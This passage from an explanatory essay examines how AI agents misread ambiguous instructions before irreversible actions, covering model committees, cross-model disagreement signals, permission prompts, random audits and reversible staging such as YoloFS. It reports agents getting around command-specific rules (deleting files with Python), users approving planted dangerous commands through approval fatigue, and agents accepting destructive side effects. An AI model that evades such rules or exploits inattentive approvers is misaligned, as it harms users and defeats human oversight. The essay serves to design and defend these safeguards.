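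*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording the ambiguities themselves. In one of its 570 simulated cases, a user wants theatre tickets for "the product leads" and asks the agent to pay with "the card we used last time". Nobody has listed the product leads, and the agent finds three saved cards. The scoring criteria specify ambiguities that the agent must raise before it books, so they can show that it missed one. But Chen and colleagues tested agents individually, so their results don't show how often a committee would have agreed on the wrong card.

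*π-Bench* and *AmbiBench* record what the user wanted, but they measure how well one agent fulfils those wishes. Adding a committee would be fairly simple. Researchers would separately collect each member's interpretation of every instruction, keep the instructions on which all members agreed, and count how often the user had meant something else.

However, the test would need about 3,000 unanimous cases with no misreadings to put an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate.

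## What can be done when the committee is silent?

If all nine members take "old" to mean unused for a year, the vote gives the agent no reason to ask, even if the user meant something else. Developers can try to make the committee better at exposing its own mistakes, or add protection that works even when every member agrees.

### Members from different families

An obvious first step is to choose members from different companies' model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using the linear probes that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With their main type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

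The rise is partly an artifact of the sample. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The table below excludes them and separates the false agreement expected by chance from the amount added by correlation.

| | Main probe, same family | Main probe, different families | Second probe, same family | Second probe, different families |
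|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Overlap from chance | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Overlap from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing the correlation by a fifth or less removes about one percentage point of false agreement at best. The other half depends on how often each model is wrong, which mixing model families does not improve. If two models are each wrong on 21% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept about 10.4% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.30 would reduce that to 9.4%, and so would lowering each model's error rate to about 19%.

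Chen found a clearer benefit from variety by comparing different models with repeated samples of a single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among repeated samples and 0.42 among six different models with similar accuracy. When three votes decided each answer, the different models were more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of dividing the samples. On competition mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

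The two results are compatible, because replacing repeated samples with different models reduced the correlation far more than drawing the models from several families instead of one. An agent's developers should probably prioritize using several models over choosing models from different makers.

Similar accuracy among members also mattered in Chen's comparison. Across all 455 groups of three models from a pool of 15, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. An agent that asks whenever any member dissents avoids this problem, but weak members then cause it to ask more needless questions.

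### Doubt that a vote hides

A committee member can vote for the unused accounts while giving the closed ones a probability of 40%. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this kind of information. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it and assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

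exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the second model's probability for each one. A one-token answer with a probability of 95% has a perplexity of 1.05. At 60% the perplexity is 1.67, although the second model would still have chosen the same answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested this with seven fairly small models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. But the signal fails when the second model has the same knowledge gaps. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing, while the figure for Mistral's own uncertainty was 85%.

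Perplexity's main advantage is that the second model doesn't have to write anything, which saves computation. Gorbett and Jana also had the second model write its own answer and compared the two answers. This worked about as well as perplexity on MMLU (76% against 75%) and much better on school mathematics (90% against 62%). An agent's committee already makes that comparison, and only before irreversible actions, so the saving matters little here. Perplexity is more useful as an extra check on unanimous votes.

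*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds up two kinds of disagreement: how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning from one another, and how much more they differ from other models' answers. Suppose a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95, and their average similarity to other models' answers is 0.60. The first component is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, the second is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and the total is 0.40. With repeated sampling alone, the score would be 0.05 and the model would seem nearly certain.

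They compared the total with the first component alone, using ten samples for each. Across ten tasks and five models, the total separated wrong answers from correct ones better on average, by up to 15 percentage points on the same scale. For GPT-4o on short factual questions, it ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones 70% of the time, compared with 59% for repeated sampling. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 58% and 53%.

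The gain was small on AmbigQA, the dataset that includes ambiguous questions. When the models declined the 20% of questions with the highest scores, their accuracy on the rest was 60.2% with the total and 59.5% with repeated sampling. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, accuracy was 69.2% with the total and 66.2% with repeated sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their score works best when there is one correct answer and can underestimate uncertainty if all the models had similar training data.

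### Putting the opposite claim to the models

Checking models for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share that error.

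The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those, the check shows a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. The check misses the other four pairs because both models rejected the true claim, which makes their answers consistent.

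After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors the models shared. Better analysis of the same verdicts cannot expose the rest, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would turn two consistent wrong answers into two consistent right ones without changing the verdicts.

An agent could ask each member whether the user meant the unused accounts, and then separately whether the user meant some other set. Members that answer "yes" to both are too willing to agree. But members with a firm default reading will answer "yes" and then "no" whether or not the user meant the previous-system accounts, so the check is weakest at catching a wrong default reading, which is the mistake that matters most here.

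### Asking for readings instead of a verdict

Su and Cardie found that models often recognise an ambiguity when asked about it directly, so the agent could have each member list several readings before choosing one. The agent could then compare which accounts each reading would delete. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes something similar for ordinary answers, where a model produces several answers, each with an explicit interpretation, so that it doesn't silently commit to one.

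The ambiguities a model lists may not be real. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, asked six models to find up to three ambiguities in a written plan for analysing particle collisions and to give two readings of each. One real ambiguity was whether "exactly one lepton" applied to electrons and muons together or to each kind separately. Each model did this ten times. ChatGPT first classified the reports, and Hammad and Nojiri then reviewed its classifications.

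| Model | Useful | Partly useful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 79 | 55 |

The two largest models produced 30 of the 38 useful reports. Current models are far stronger than any of these and would probably do better. The "partly useful" column includes poorly worded questions and questions about choices already settled in the plan. The models also raised the order of the selection steps 42 times, and none of those reports was useful.

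The models filled 172 of the 180 slots, so a request for ambiguities nearly always produces some. The test used a single plan that did contain ambiguities, so it doesn't show how many a model would report in a clear plan. Hammad and Nojiri's fuller version of the tool also gives the model a list of ambiguities that experts know are common in the field. A company could do the same with words that have caused confusion before, such as "old".

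Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies on AmbigQA with a simulated user. Compared with using no special strategy, the strategy that produced the most questions reduced wrong assumptions from an average of 0.81 to 0.28, but irrelevant questions rose from 0.02 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous wording, which in many cases seemed deliberately brief and did no harm. Comparing planned effects would filter out most of these harmless cases, but not a far-fetched reading that selects different rows, such as the accounts of elderly customers.

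An agent could also assign each member a reading of the instruction to argue for. This would stop the members from all defending the same default, but somebody must supply the readings first, and a model can argue fluently for a bad one. There seems to be no direct test of this on ambiguous instructions. Under the expected-loss rule, any reading with more than a 0.1% chance of being right justifies a question before a permanent deletion, so an agent that lists readings will ask before most deletions. The list would then mainly improve the question, because the user would see the previous-system accounts among the options.

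### Confirmation for listed actions

The agent could ask before every action on a fixed list. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules that ordinary users write about consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. Such a rule works even if every model misreads the instruction. An agent can also ask when a situation is unfamiliar, as in the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, but a list is much easier to build.

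The list has to name effects rather than commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and found that agents often got around rules about particular commands. For example, a rule against the standard delete command does not stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python.

Confirmation also relies on users reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the prompts. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 AI agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

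The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

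Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, and people may be more careful with their own customers' records. On the other hand, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a command that deletes unused accounts looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't stop to think about what "old" meant. A classifier has the same difficulty, because it can recognise that a mass deletion is risky, but what the user meant may not appear in anything it reads.

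If users catch only 13.6% of misreadings when asked to confirm, most misreadings will remain. Suppose a unanimous committee misreads 2% of deletion requests. Even with confirmation, the agent would make the wrong deletion 1.7% of the time. To meet the 0.1% limit, users would have to catch 95% of the misreadings.

The form of the question may matter as much as the number of questions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly appropriate. Users may also reject plans for many reasons besides a misreading. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with plans than with permission prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt in current products shows a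 raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge.

An agent about to delete accounts could instead list the groups of accounts that "old" might refer to and ask the user to choose one or give a different answer. The user can't answer that question with a reflexive "yes". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests showing whether each action is recoverable and reserving stronger warnings for actions that aren't. The stronger warnings would help only if they stayed rare.

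### Checking unanimous cases at random

The agent can estimate how often a unanimous committee is wrong by picking some unanimous cases at random and asking the user what the instruction meant before it acts. If the committee were wrong in 1% of unanimous cases, 300 checks would find no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so finding none puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. One error in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

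Chen applies the same reasoning to the 130 multiple-choice science questions, each of which at least one model answered correctly, and reports an upper limit of 3% on how often all the models fail. The calculation used here gives 2.3%. Chen's figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

A limit of 1% is much too high for permanent deletions, and even establishing that limit takes time. An agent that checks one unanimous case in 20 would have to handle 6,000 of them to complete 300 checks. In the meantime, it would prevent only about one miss in 20. The result also describes the average instruction during that period, and could become outdated when the company changes its models or its database.

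Inattentive users would make the figure misleading. If users noticed only 13.6% of the misreadings, as in Anthropic's experiment, 300 checks with no reported misreading would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7.3%. The agent should therefore ask users what they meant without first showing them the committee's answer.

Developers can find more mistakes per check by choosing suspicious cases to review. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two models accepted by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. Among the least certain 10%, about 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of claims picked at random. Reviewing that tenth would find a little under a quarter of all false agreements. This ranking requires access to the models' activations. Developers also can't calculate the overall miss rate from a sample chosen this way, so the agent would still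 need some random checks.

### Making the deletion reversible

Every remedy so far tries to get the reading right before the agent acts. The alternative is to make a wrong reading less harmful. In the incidents Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of those with a known outcome were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair, so there is plenty of harm to reduce.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that records an agent's edits and deletions separately and leaves the original files unchanged. The agent sees the files as if the changes had been made, so it can continue working. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect the effects and return to an earlier state. The agent can't commit its own changes, so at the end the user reviews them all together and either commits or discards them.

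They tested it with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect. In eight, the agent saw the list of changed files, recognised the damage and restored an earlier snapshot. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. The deleted files were still recoverable because the user hadn't committed the change.

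A misread instruction would look like those three cases. An agent that takes "old" to mean unused expects 3,000 deletions, so seeing them won't make it reconsider. Only the user's review can catch the mistake, and Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how often people would notice it because they used an automated program in place of a user. Holding changes back does reduce interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it succeeded about equally often.

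A database can offer similar protection. The agent can hide the accounts and schedule their permanent deletion for 30 days later. It can keep a backup that it cannot delete. It can also show a preview with the number of accounts, how many are still open and a few names.

Whether a delay removes the need to ask depends on whether someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose restoring the accounts takes 20 minutes, losing them permanently wastes 2,000 minutes, and there is a 10% chance that nobody notices within 30 days. A wrong deletion then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 218 minutes. If asking takes 2 minutes, the agent can act without asking when its reading is at least 99.1% likely to be right. That threshold would be 90% if someone were certain to notice, and 99.9%, the same as without a delay, if nobody would.

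The agent can improve those odds by telling the user what it has hidden and when the permanent deletion will happen. It can also ask its question during the 30 days, when the user has time to answer and nothing is waiting on the reply. For most deletions, this is probably better than interrupting the user beforehand.

Some effects can't be held in a staging area. If deleting an account automatically emails the customer, restoring the account doesn't recall the email. A payment may be impossible to recover, and once an agent has read a password, no snapshot can make it secret again. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before it lets an agent read sensitive files. Sometimes the action is also meant to be permanent. If a customer wants a company to erase their data, keeping a hidden copy would defeat the purpose. In these cases the agent still has to establish what the user meant before it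 acts.
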